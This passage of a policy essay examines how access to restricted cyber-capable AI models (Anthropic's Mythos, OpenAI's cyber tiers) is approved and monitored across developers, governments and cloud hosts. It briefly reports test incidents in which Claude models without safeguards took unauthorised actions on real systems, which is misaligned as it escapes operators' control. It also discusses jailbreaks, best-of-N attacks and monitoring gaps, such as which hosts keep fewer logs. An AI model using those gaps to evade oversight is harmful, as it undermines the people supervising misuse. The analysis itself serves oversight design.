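With invented figures of $200,000 for c and $300,000 for d, the company gains from reporting only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%. A company that keeps its prompts out of OpenAI's logs may reasonably think the chance is lower. Clause 6 gives the company more reason to stay silent if the victim doesn't yet know who attacked it, because a report might lead to a claim with no upper limit.

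Real companies also weigh things this sum leaves out. Security firms depend on their reputation, the employee's colleagues may talk, and some managers will report because they promised to. OpenAI could still encourage reporting at little expense by promising to keep access open for customers that report promptly and cooperate. The cost of reporting might then fall to $50,000, while a company caught staying silent would still lose the full $500,000, so the threshold would drop to 10%. The addendum makes no such promise. OpenAI may be lenient in practice, but a customer reading clause 5 just after an incident can rely only on OpenAI's discretion.

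## Claude Mythos: the company's list and the government's list

OpenAI lets any security team apply for its cyber tools, whereas Anthropic began with a list of organisations it had chosen itself. Within three months the US government had objected to additions to that list, forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and written its own list. Anthropic ran the models regardless of who chose the customers, so it and its cloud partners kept the usage records.

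### Anthropic chooses the first fifty

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, and had worked out how to exploit many of them. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had similar tools.

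Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on the code of any member could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how badly an organisation needs defending but not how well it controls its own staff. It probably favours recipients that are hard to monitor, because a company whose software reaches 100 million people tends to have thousands of engineers and a long chain of suppliers.

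Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, so it had little to gain from sales at first. It asked partners to share what they learned about software flaws with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report on the subject within 90 days. The announcement set up no similar exchange of information about partners' staff who might misuse the model.

### The vendor incident

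Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Arab News' summary, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), adds that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

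Anthropic's statements are much narrower. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, a spokesperson confirmed that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of an outside vendor, one of a small number that help it develop its models. So far, the company had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The claims about how many people had access, when it began and whether their purpose was harmless come only from Bloomberg's source.

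If the report is right, the leak came from a supplier to Anthropic, which approves access, rather than from any of the fifty or so organisations on the list. A list of approved organisations covers only some of the ways to reach the model, because contractors, test systems and shared accounts can have access without appearing on it. Each partner would have the same problem, because it has suppliers of its own.

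The reported purpose also matters, because automated filters look for dangerous requests and would not flag a curious outsider asking for help with a website. To notice such a person, a monitor also has to track how credentials are used, including which account signed in, from which device and place, and whether one person could plausibly be behind all the activity. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists, though it may already have had suspicions.

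David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the firm Contrast Security, thought a leak almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people inside the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. (He also assumed that China must already have the model, for which he offered no evidence.) His main point follows from simple probability. If n people have access and each has a chance q of letting an outsider in, then

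P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose 50 organisations each give access to 40 people, and one person in 1,000 would share that access or have it stolen. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. With 120 organisations, it rises to 99%. If Anthropic instead keeps to 50 organisations and better sign-in controls cut the individual risk to one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and the formula overstates the danger if most of the risk is concentrated in a few careless companies. Still, a rule on passwords could reduce the risk more than months of debate over whether to admit a fifty-first organisation.

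### The White House objects to seventy more

Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House told the company it disagreed. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Bloomberg cited an anonymous administration official. The White House objected that more users meant more potential for misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the National Security Agency was already using.

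Anthropic disputed the second ground. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, a spokesperson said, "Compute is not a constraint," and described the talks about new members as collaborative.

A company that approves its own customers may admit too many because they pay. A government that is independent of the company can also have an interest in the decision. Under the computing argument, officials have a reason to keep out even trustworthy applicants, because their agencies share the servers with everyone they admit.

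At this stage officials could only try to persuade Anthropic. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. It said it had first spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry and the US government, and that each new organisation would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. Neither side has explained whether those requirements resolved the White House's objection or officials dropped it. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the membership at about 200 firms in early June.

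CyberScoop reported that the administration issued an executive order on AI security a few hours after Anthropic's announcement. The order asked companies to voluntarily let the government test advanced models before release, and it did not create a licensing scheme. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### The letter of 12 June

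On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 came with strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it to a small group through Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. The arrangement resembles the two-version design in the Google DeepMind paper.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

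Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A host can enforce an approver's condition only if its records contain the relevant facts. Anthropic identified its customers by account, organisation and payment card, but Lutnick's condition depended on nationality. The American hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 to check its own software lost access for a reason that did not apply to it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on users' nationality.

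The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models should stay locked until the government had hardened its own security systems. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers had tested Fable 5, not Mythos. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, much weaker models could reproduce the results. It also said that government researchers had tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

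The warning came from Amazon, which Anthropic had approved as a Glasswing partner and which also sold access to Anthropic's models. It reached both Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Such warnings are useful because an approved company with skilled researchers may notice a weakness before the developer does. But this warning concerned what the safeguards would let through and did not identify a customer who had misused either model. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm.

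### The case for the order and the objections to it

Commerce officials worry about diversion, in which an item goes to an approved buyer and ends up with someone else. With a hosted model, the item is access, and the April report described such a diversion. Anthropic had also given officials reason to doubt its safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. One week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered good enough. An official who heard within days that researchers had found a way round them could reasonably want the model shut down before learning the details, because a temporary shutdown is easy to reverse and the theft of a database is not.

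Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to question whether the law allowed the ban on foreign users. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said they understood that Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, under a rule about foreign military intelligence. They asked for the facts behind any finding that the models posed an unacceptable risk of such use. They also asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology. A ban on all foreign users is a very wide response to a risk from foreign armies, because it also covers allied hospitals and universities.

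Their other questions were about criteria. They asked whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard. They also asked whether anyone had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Unless the criteria are disclosed, a company can't meet them and a monitor can't check whether recipients do.

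Andrew Reddie, who directs a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a more basic difficulty in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Export controls regulate things that cross borders, but the weights of Anthropic's models stay on American servers and only their use crosses borders. Reddie accepted that Commerce's powers look broad enough to cover AI and that the department had signalled for years that it thought so. But it is unsettled whether those powers reach a person who only sends questions to a model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

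The lack of published criteria mattered more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk, after contract talks broke down over limits that Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. There is no good evidence that this dispute caused the June order, and Amazon's findings are enough to explain it. But without stated reasons, rivals and customers had no way to tell a security decision from a political one. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statute and a transparent process for doing so.

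The companies' lists drew similar complaints. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that the two companies had gained power over competition in the security industry by choosing which defenders get the best tools. A firm that Anthropic turns down can still try OpenAI, but a firm left off the Commerce Department's list has nowhere else to apply for that model.

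### The government's list, and a similar one for OpenAI

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in the attached Annex A and to their foreign employees. Anthropic could also let its own foreign staff use the model again. The order still covered Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

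Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He did not describe the safeguards, except to say that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols and standards. He reserved the right to change Annex A at any time. Anthropic described those readmitted as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and later as US organisations. Many of the organisations Anthropic had approved in more than 15 countries were therefore still waiting.

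OpenAI announced its preview of GPT-5.6 for government-approved customers the same day, at the administration's request, with wider release to follow in the coming weeks. Wingrove and Metz reported that the action against Anthropic had reverberated at OpenAI, which may explain why a request was enough. Officials got much the same result from both companies, but the request to OpenAI left less of a record and gave its customers no order to challenge. The Anthropic letters at least set out a legal requirement that members of Congress could question and a court might review.

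On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) quotes his statement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, had evaluated the diversion risks that the models "now" presented. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The main change Anthropic described was a new filter that stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The filter limits what Fable 5 will do for unvetted users, but it does little to prevent diversion of Mythos 5, whose approved users already have fewer safeguards.

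Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic did not reopen Mythos 5 to its whole Glasswing list. It restored access for the US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, and said it was still coordinating with officials about the other domestic and international partners.

| Stage | Who approved recipients | Who could see use | Who could revoke | What passed between company and government |
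|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April: Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic | Discussions of the model's abilities |
| 2 June: about 150 additions | Anthropic, after work with officials | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic | An objection to the earlier plan, then several weeks of talks |
| 12 June: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce, for all foreign nationals | Nobody had access | Commerce, by ordering Anthropic to act | A letter without specific reasons, and verbal evidence |
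| 26 June: Mythos 5 | Commerce, through Annex A | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Commerce could strike a name, and Anthropic could close an account | The list, and Anthropic's promise to work on protocols |
| 26 June: GPT-5.6 preview | The administration | OpenAI | OpenAI, with officials able to press for it | A request, and the government's approvals |
| 30 June: both Anthropic models | Anthropic, still coordinating on Mythos 5 | Anthropic and its cloud partners | Anthropic | Promised warnings of significant misuse |

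### What the Commerce Department could monitor

BIS itself separates approval from monitoring. Export Administration writes the rules and decides licence applications, while Export Enforcement investigates violations and carries out end-use checks. In an end-use check, an officer visits a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. Both branches answer to the same under secretary, so this is the mild kind of separation, between teams in one organisation.

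End-use checks work poorly for a hosted model. They suit equipment such as a machine tool, which has a serial number and stands on a factory floor. An officer who visited a bank on the approved list would see employees typing into a browser. Evidence of diversion would be in the sign-in records and request logs, which belong to Anthropic or the bank's cloud provider. The officer would have to request those records and know what to ask about.

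The form of the 26 June letter made checking even harder. Under the 12 June order, Anthropic would have had to apply for individual licences. A licence can set conditions on who uses an item and for what, and an enforcement officer can compare the buyer's conduct with those conditions. Lutnick instead exempted everyone on Annex A from needing a licence. This was faster, which mattered to defenders who had lost a tool they relied on. But it gave the enforcement branch only a list of names, with no declared purpose to check each organisation's use against.

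Commerce has people who understand the models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Most regulators couldn't do such expert work, but these tests show how a model responds to the testers, and they can't detect that an engineer at an approved water company has lent his account to a friend.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to important models and their safeguards, and technical staff to help with the tests. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and send them its threat reports before publication. The notifications and reports come closest to letting officials monitor how the models are used, though officials will hear only about misuse that Anthropic has found and judged significant.

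The government can also give the company information. If intelligence had shown that a firm on Annex A worked for a foreign army, officials could have removed it from the list and Anthropic could have closed its account the same day. But the department that controlled the list in June depended on Anthropic, whose list it had replaced, for information about misuse by the staff of a genuine bank. Reddie reached a similar conclusion about the whole approach, arguing that controlling who may use a model requires someone to watch users and judge their intent, and that this work falls to the companies.

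### Access since July

Anthropic now takes applications for Mythos. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to some of its other models. It added three tiers and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest. By November the programme also covered Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as of the start of December.

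| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on test targets, and building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

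Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, so officials still take part in approving new applicants, five months after Lutnick gave up the legal power to require it. Anthropic doesn't name the agency involved or say whether it can veto an applicant. A firm that has been waiting for months can't tell whether Anthropic or the government is holding up its case.

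The evidence requirements deal well with one weakness in the worked example, where an approver put a forged letter on file. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as to a public register or certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show membership of a recognised incident-response body or a testing accreditation. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of registration, public information about its testing services, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. That document can be a client reference, and clients can be invented, so this route is probably easier to abuse.

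Several conditions would have made the incident Bloomberg reported less likely, whether or not Anthropic wrote them with it in mind. Organisations in the upper two tiers must attest that they use phishing-resistant sign-ins, replace API keys at least every seven days, run background checks and issue their own devices. In Anthropic's developer console, they can't use API keys for this work. They may add only people from the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its user limit there, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users. A company that depends on outside testers can't give them its credentials, because the testing firm has to apply for itself.

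The limits also leave fewer people to monitor. Lindner guessed that thousands had access across the first 40 or so companies. Even if 200 Glasswing members each filled their 25 places, 5,000 people would have access, each on a named team. The weak point is that customers only "attest" that they have run the background checks, and Anthropic may not learn otherwise until something goes wrong.

A security firm needs further approval before it can use the models for clients. In the simplest permitted arrangement, its staff run the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let the firm's customers send their own requests to the model. These limits keep the model's users within an organisation that Anthropic has vetted, which Anthropic could not be sure of in April.

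### Who reads the warnings

Anthropic still does most of the monitoring itself, but it plans to pass part of it to customers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, by default the company keeps requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for at least 30 days and runs automated checks on both. The verification programme also requires human review of the warnings from these checks by default.

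Banks, law firms and hospitals disliked the retention rule because they handle secrets they may not be free to share. On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warning straight to the customer, without an Anthropic employee having to read it. The customer's security team now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security noted in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

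This division is sensible for stolen credentials, because the customer can phone the employee whose account shows odd activity, and its reviewers may already have clearance to read the files involved. But if the warning concerns an attack by the customer's own staff, the customer has the same reason to stay silent as OpenAI's customers do. Anthropic could reduce the problem by receiving just a count of each customer's serious warnings and asking about any that stayed open for more than a few days, which would reveal little about a bank's secrets.

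At the start of December the new system was not yet generally available. Meanwhile, Anthropic lets programme members with an existing exemption from data retention keep it for internal work, including with Mythos 5.2. Its filters still check their requests as they arrive, but Anthropic introduced retention because such checks alone can miss attacks spread over many sessions. Some customers can therefore use a model with reduced safeguards without leaving a stored record that Anthropic can search. They may well be its most reputable customers, but the first Glasswing list was also full of reputable companies.

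### What outside reviewers examine

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's models more closely than how it supervises those given access to them. CAISI tested the safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic started a programme for independent security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced plans for an independent review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The review concerns test incidents in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. It may improve how Anthropic and its contractors run tests, but it won't show how quickly Anthropic notices an approved customer doing something similar.

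When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects. Such a body could audit the monitoring directly. It might open accounts at cooperating customers, stage harmless misuse, such as sharing an account between two cities or attacking a server built for the test, and record how many cases the monitor catches and how long each takes. These tests would provide an estimate of the cases the monitor misses, which a company's own reports of misuse cannot.

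The more cases the auditor stages, the more a perfect score shows about the monitor's miss rate. A monitor with a true miss rate of m will catch all of n independent cases with probability (1 − m)^n. If it misses 10% of cases, it will catch 30 out of 30 only about 4% of the time, so after a perfect score on 30 cases the auditor could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 10%. The auditor would need about 300 cases without a failure to be as confident that the rate is below 1%. Real attackers would also be more inventive than the auditor, so even a perfect score would put only a rough limit on the misses. Once customers hold their own logs, the auditor would have to stage cases at several of them, because different people will read the warnings at each.

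## Models sold through cloud platforms

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud platform, often one that already runs their other software, rather than directly from the company that trained it. The developer trains the model, a cloud company hosts it, a business customer builds it into a product or gives it to staff, and an end user types the request. The host knows the customer's account but often not the end user. The developer has tested the model and knows best how it could be misused, but may not see any of the requests.

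Amazon's Bedrock service uses engineering as well as contracts to keep model developers out. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs each developer's models in accounts that belong to the Bedrock team and that developers can't access. AWS advertises this privacy, promising in *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* never to share customers' inputs and outputs with developers. By contrast, OpenAI by default keeps monitoring logs of all use of its own API for up to 30 days. If a customer moves from that API to Bedrock, OpenAI can no longer see its requests.

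Customers can also choose from more hosts than before. According to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had tied most OpenAI services to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The two companies revised the partnership in April 2026, and Amazon began offering OpenAI models the next day.

### What each host keeps and reads

In 2024, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* said that Azure stored all prompts and answers from nearly all customers for up to 30 days, in the customer's region. Automated systems looked for abuse, and Microsoft's reviewers could open only what those systems had flagged. Microsoft stated that OpenAI had no access to this data. Microsoft Tech Community, a company blog, says instead that Azure may capture a sample of a customer's prompts and answers after detecting possible misuse.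 A sample might leave out what led up to an alert, which a reviewer could see in the full record.

Amazon's rules for retaining and reviewing traffic depend on who made the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, says that for OpenAI's models, except those with published weights, AWS keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, and only automated systems analyse it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic, and its employees may read what the classifiers flag. In both cases, AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, and that AWS does the reviewing itself. Anthropic therefore sets the requirement for human review of suspicious requests to Fable, and Amazon employees carry it out.

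Google also applies different logging rules to different models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that for ordinary models, Google may log prompts after a classifier detects suspicious activity and keep them for up to 90 days. For "Advanced AI" from other developers, which includes Claude Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra and Sol, Google logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google employees may read flagged prompts under both sets of rules.

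| | Azure OpenAI (2024–25 terms) | Bedrock: OpenAI models | Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Google Cloud: "Advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | Microsoft | AWS, after OpenAI's approval for cyber models | AWS, once the customer permits review | Google, once the customer accepts an addendum; Anthropic also vets cyber users |
| What the host stores | All prompts and answers | Flagged traffic only | All prompts and answers | All prompts and answers |
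| Who runs detection | Microsoft | AWS | AWS | Google and the developers |
| When a person reads content | After a flag | Only for suspected child abuse images | After a flag | After a flag |
| What content the developer gets | None | None | None | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic goes to Anthropic; the terms are unclear for others |
| Who can suspend a customer | Microsoft | AWS; OpenAI can end cyber access | AWS or Anthropic | Google |

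Cloud platforms can keep very different records of how customers use the same model. Google stores all customer prompts to GPT-5.6 Sol for up to 30 days, while AWS stores only what a classifier flags. An attack split into harmless-looking tasks, like GTG-1002's, might never trigger a flag, so the attackers would have a reason to prefer AWS's Bedrock.

### Exemptions from human review

Microsoft lets some customers opt out of having their prompts stored and read, an arrangement it calls modified abuse monitoring. Under its 2025 terms, a customer had to meet additional eligibility criteria and apply by form. Microsoft offered the exemption to customers with highly sensitive or confidential data, and to those who did not want to let Microsoft store and read their prompts or had no right to do so. A law firm might be in both groups, since it may have promised its clients that no outsider will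 see their documents.

Microsoft's criteria for turning off abuse monitoring aren't obvious to customers. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Francesco quoted the company's statement that approved subscriptions would have abuse monitoring "turned off", with no stored prompts and no human review. He asked what approval depended on.

The 2025 terms left some monitoring in place for exempt customers. Azure's content filters check requests as they arrive and don't need to store them. Microsoft also still notified these customers of possible abuse and advised them to be ready to respond to avoid a service interruption. But it warned that detection might be less accurate without human review. An investigator who received an alert would have no prompt to read and would have to rely on the customer's explanation.

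The exemption is an access decision that weakens later monitoring. If it raised the monitor's miss rate in the worked example from one third to two thirds, the joint miss rate would double from 0.1 to 0.2. To bring it back to 0.1, the approver could let through only 15% of malicious applicants instead of 30%. Microsoft would also find it harder to learn that it had exempted the wrong customer, because it would no longer have the prompts that could reveal the mistake.

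One remedy would be to require exempt customers to keep their own logs for 30 days and show the relevant part to an agreed reviewer after a serious alert. This would protect the law firm's files when there is no such alert and still leave some evidence. A dishonest customer could delete the logs, but missing logs would be a reason to suspend the customer.

By default, Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from prompt logging on its ordinary models, without requiring an application. Customers on its standard online terms are subject to logging. This policy is easy to administer, but Google can learn little from a signed contract about whether a customer's staff will misuse a model. An August version of Google Cloud's terms also offered an opt-out form for ordinary models, but the current version omits it.

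For the more restricted models, the developer takes part in the decision. AWS decides on zero data retention for each account and model in coordination with the developer, and Anthropic manages eligibility for Claude. Google requires the developer's approval for an exemption from its Advanced AI rules. A developer may know that a model is risky but know little about a particular customer, such as a bank, so it needs the host's knowledge of that customer to decide well.

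### Different terms for the most restricted models

Anthropic changed the usual terms for its Mythos-class models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required 30-day retention on every platform. One stated reason was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each attempt may look like an ordinary refused question on its own, and the attack becomes obvious only when someone compares the attempts.

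The rule at first went further on Bedrock. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. For every earlier Bedrock model, this data had stayed within AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that if the data left AWS, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

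Amazon has since reversed this. Its current terms describe the sharing setting as a legacy option that no longer sends anything to a developer, and AWS employees now carry out the human review. This resolves the privacy complaint, but the reviewers are now people who didn't build the model. The current list of models that require human review includes Fable 5 and 5.1 but not Mythos 5, which AWS had grouped with Fable in June. The list doesn't show whether Mythos customers have different terms or can no longer use Bedrock.

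AWS also exempts customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from data retention until 31 December 2026, after which it will store their traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic plans to offer these safeguards, which leave the logs with the customer, on all three hosts. In Anthropic's announcement, a bank that is evidently Wells Fargo praised the "split" between custody of the data and detection. Such a split would let the people who know Claude best design the detection without holding a bank's files.

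Google sets separate terms for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its flagship model for cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, storing them inside the customer's environment. Its employees may read flagged prompts from customers on its online terms but, by default, not from customers with a Master Agreement. The rules for other developers' Advanced AI list no such exemption. A Google employee could therefore read flagged requests that a customer with a Master Agreement sends to Claude Fable, a public model with strong safeguards, but by default not those it sends to Google's permissive cyber model.

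AWS stores only flagged traffic to GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's most permissive model on Bedrock at its August launch, and applies the same rule to OpenAI's general-purpose models there. But it stores all traffic to Anthropic's Fable 5, which refuses many more requests. This is nearly the reverse of a rule based on risk. Most likely, each developer negotiated its own conditions, and Anthropic insisted on retention.

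### A suspicious request to GPT-5.6-Cyber on Bedrock

OpenAI and AWS brought the Daybreak tiers to Bedrock in August 2026. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, a customer first enrols in Trusted Access for Cyber with OpenAI and then asks its AWS account team for access. OpenAI therefore approves customers, while AWS hosts the models. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes the enrolment requirement but not who monitors customers afterwards.

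Suppose the forty-person security firm from the earlier example has Red approval and uses GPT-5.6-Cyber on Bedrock. One of its testers asks the model for help breaking into the server of a hospital that is not a client. The model may well comply, because Red is meant to reduce refusals.

AWS's classifiers check the request. If they flag it, AWS keeps it for automated analysis, but no AWS employee reads it, because OpenAI doesn't require human review. If the firm has arranged zero data retention, AWS doesn't store it either. AWS (2026) also says its hardware prevents its own operators from seeing prompts while the model processes them.

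AWS may then email the firm to ask how it is using the model. It can suspend the firm for breaking the rules or not replying. But the email goes to the address on the AWS account, and in a small firm the person who reads that inbox might be the tester under suspicion.

The firm is in the best position to judge the request, since it knows who its clients are and can ask the tester for a permission letter. Its AWS logs should also help it identify which employee used the account. An email from AWS would surely give it enough reason for suspicion that the addendum would require it to notify OpenAI. But it has the same incentive to stay silent as OpenAI's direct customers do, and OpenAI is less likely to find out.

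OpenAI can suspend the firm, but first it has to learn about the request. AWS says that customers need not agree to share their data with OpenAI. Yet CyberScoop reported OpenAI's assurance that it would have Red organisations closely monitored and supervised, and AWS says that stronger monitoring accompanies the lower rate of refusals. AWS could be doing this on OpenAI's behalf. If so, neither the addendum nor AWS's documentation explains how, and several practical questions remain open:

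- whether AWS tells OpenAI about flagged requests, or about a customer it has suspended;
- whether AWS can consult the firm's application to OpenAI, which describes its work;
- whether OpenAI helped design the classifiers, which must distinguish authorised attacks from crimes;
- how OpenAI's approval of particular user IDs and keys applies to people who sign in through AWS;
- how quickly AWS cuts off a customer after OpenAI withdraws approval.

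The second question affects many customers who have done nothing wrong. Penetration testers routinely ask for attack code, and without the approval record AWS can't easily tell which of them OpenAI has approved to do so. The same problem could arise outside cybersecurity. AWS advises public bodies that a developer may, through an exception process, lift some restrictions on uses such as policing. If a host doesn't know about the exception, it may treat a permitted use as a violation.

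### Should the host be the monitor?

Confidentiality is the usual reason for leaving monitoring to the host. A hospital that keeps patient records on Amazon's servers has already settled who may see them and under what rules. If its prompts also go to the model's developer, another company gains access to sensitive data. Customers told Anthropic that adding such a vendor could require them to notify all of their own clients and update contracts. Some customers would probably avoid the model altogether, and others might use it through a reseller that vetted customers less.

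The host also sells several developers' models. AWS could in principle notice an account that used Claude to scan a network and a GPT model to write the attack, whereas each developer would see only the step that used its own model. But how much AWS notices depends on what it stores. It keeps all Fable traffic but nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, so an investigator reviewing a month of activity would have only part of the sequence.

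A host also has less reason than the developer to protect a model's reputation. Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards even though Amazon sold access to the model. This is evidence that a host will report a problem with a supplier's product, but much weaker evidence that it will act against its own customers.

A cloud company may earn far more from a customer's storage and servers than from its AI use, and it could lose all of that business by suspending the customer over a few prompts. The cloud company may also have a stake in the developer's growth. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* puts the partnership that Amazon and OpenAI formed in February at up to $50 billion. The developer has an interest in sales too, so moving monitoring to the host replaces one commercial interest with another.

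The host also knows less about the model than the developer does. The developer has seen which disguised requests got past the safeguards in testing, and it can change its filters when researchers find another. A host can run those filters, but it still needs the developer to update them and explain new kinds of alerts. AWS reviewers reading Fable's flagged traffic would need this help from Anthropic even if Anthropic never saw a prompt.

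Having several hosts creates a further gap, which best-of-N jailbreaking illustrates well. If each variation of a request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

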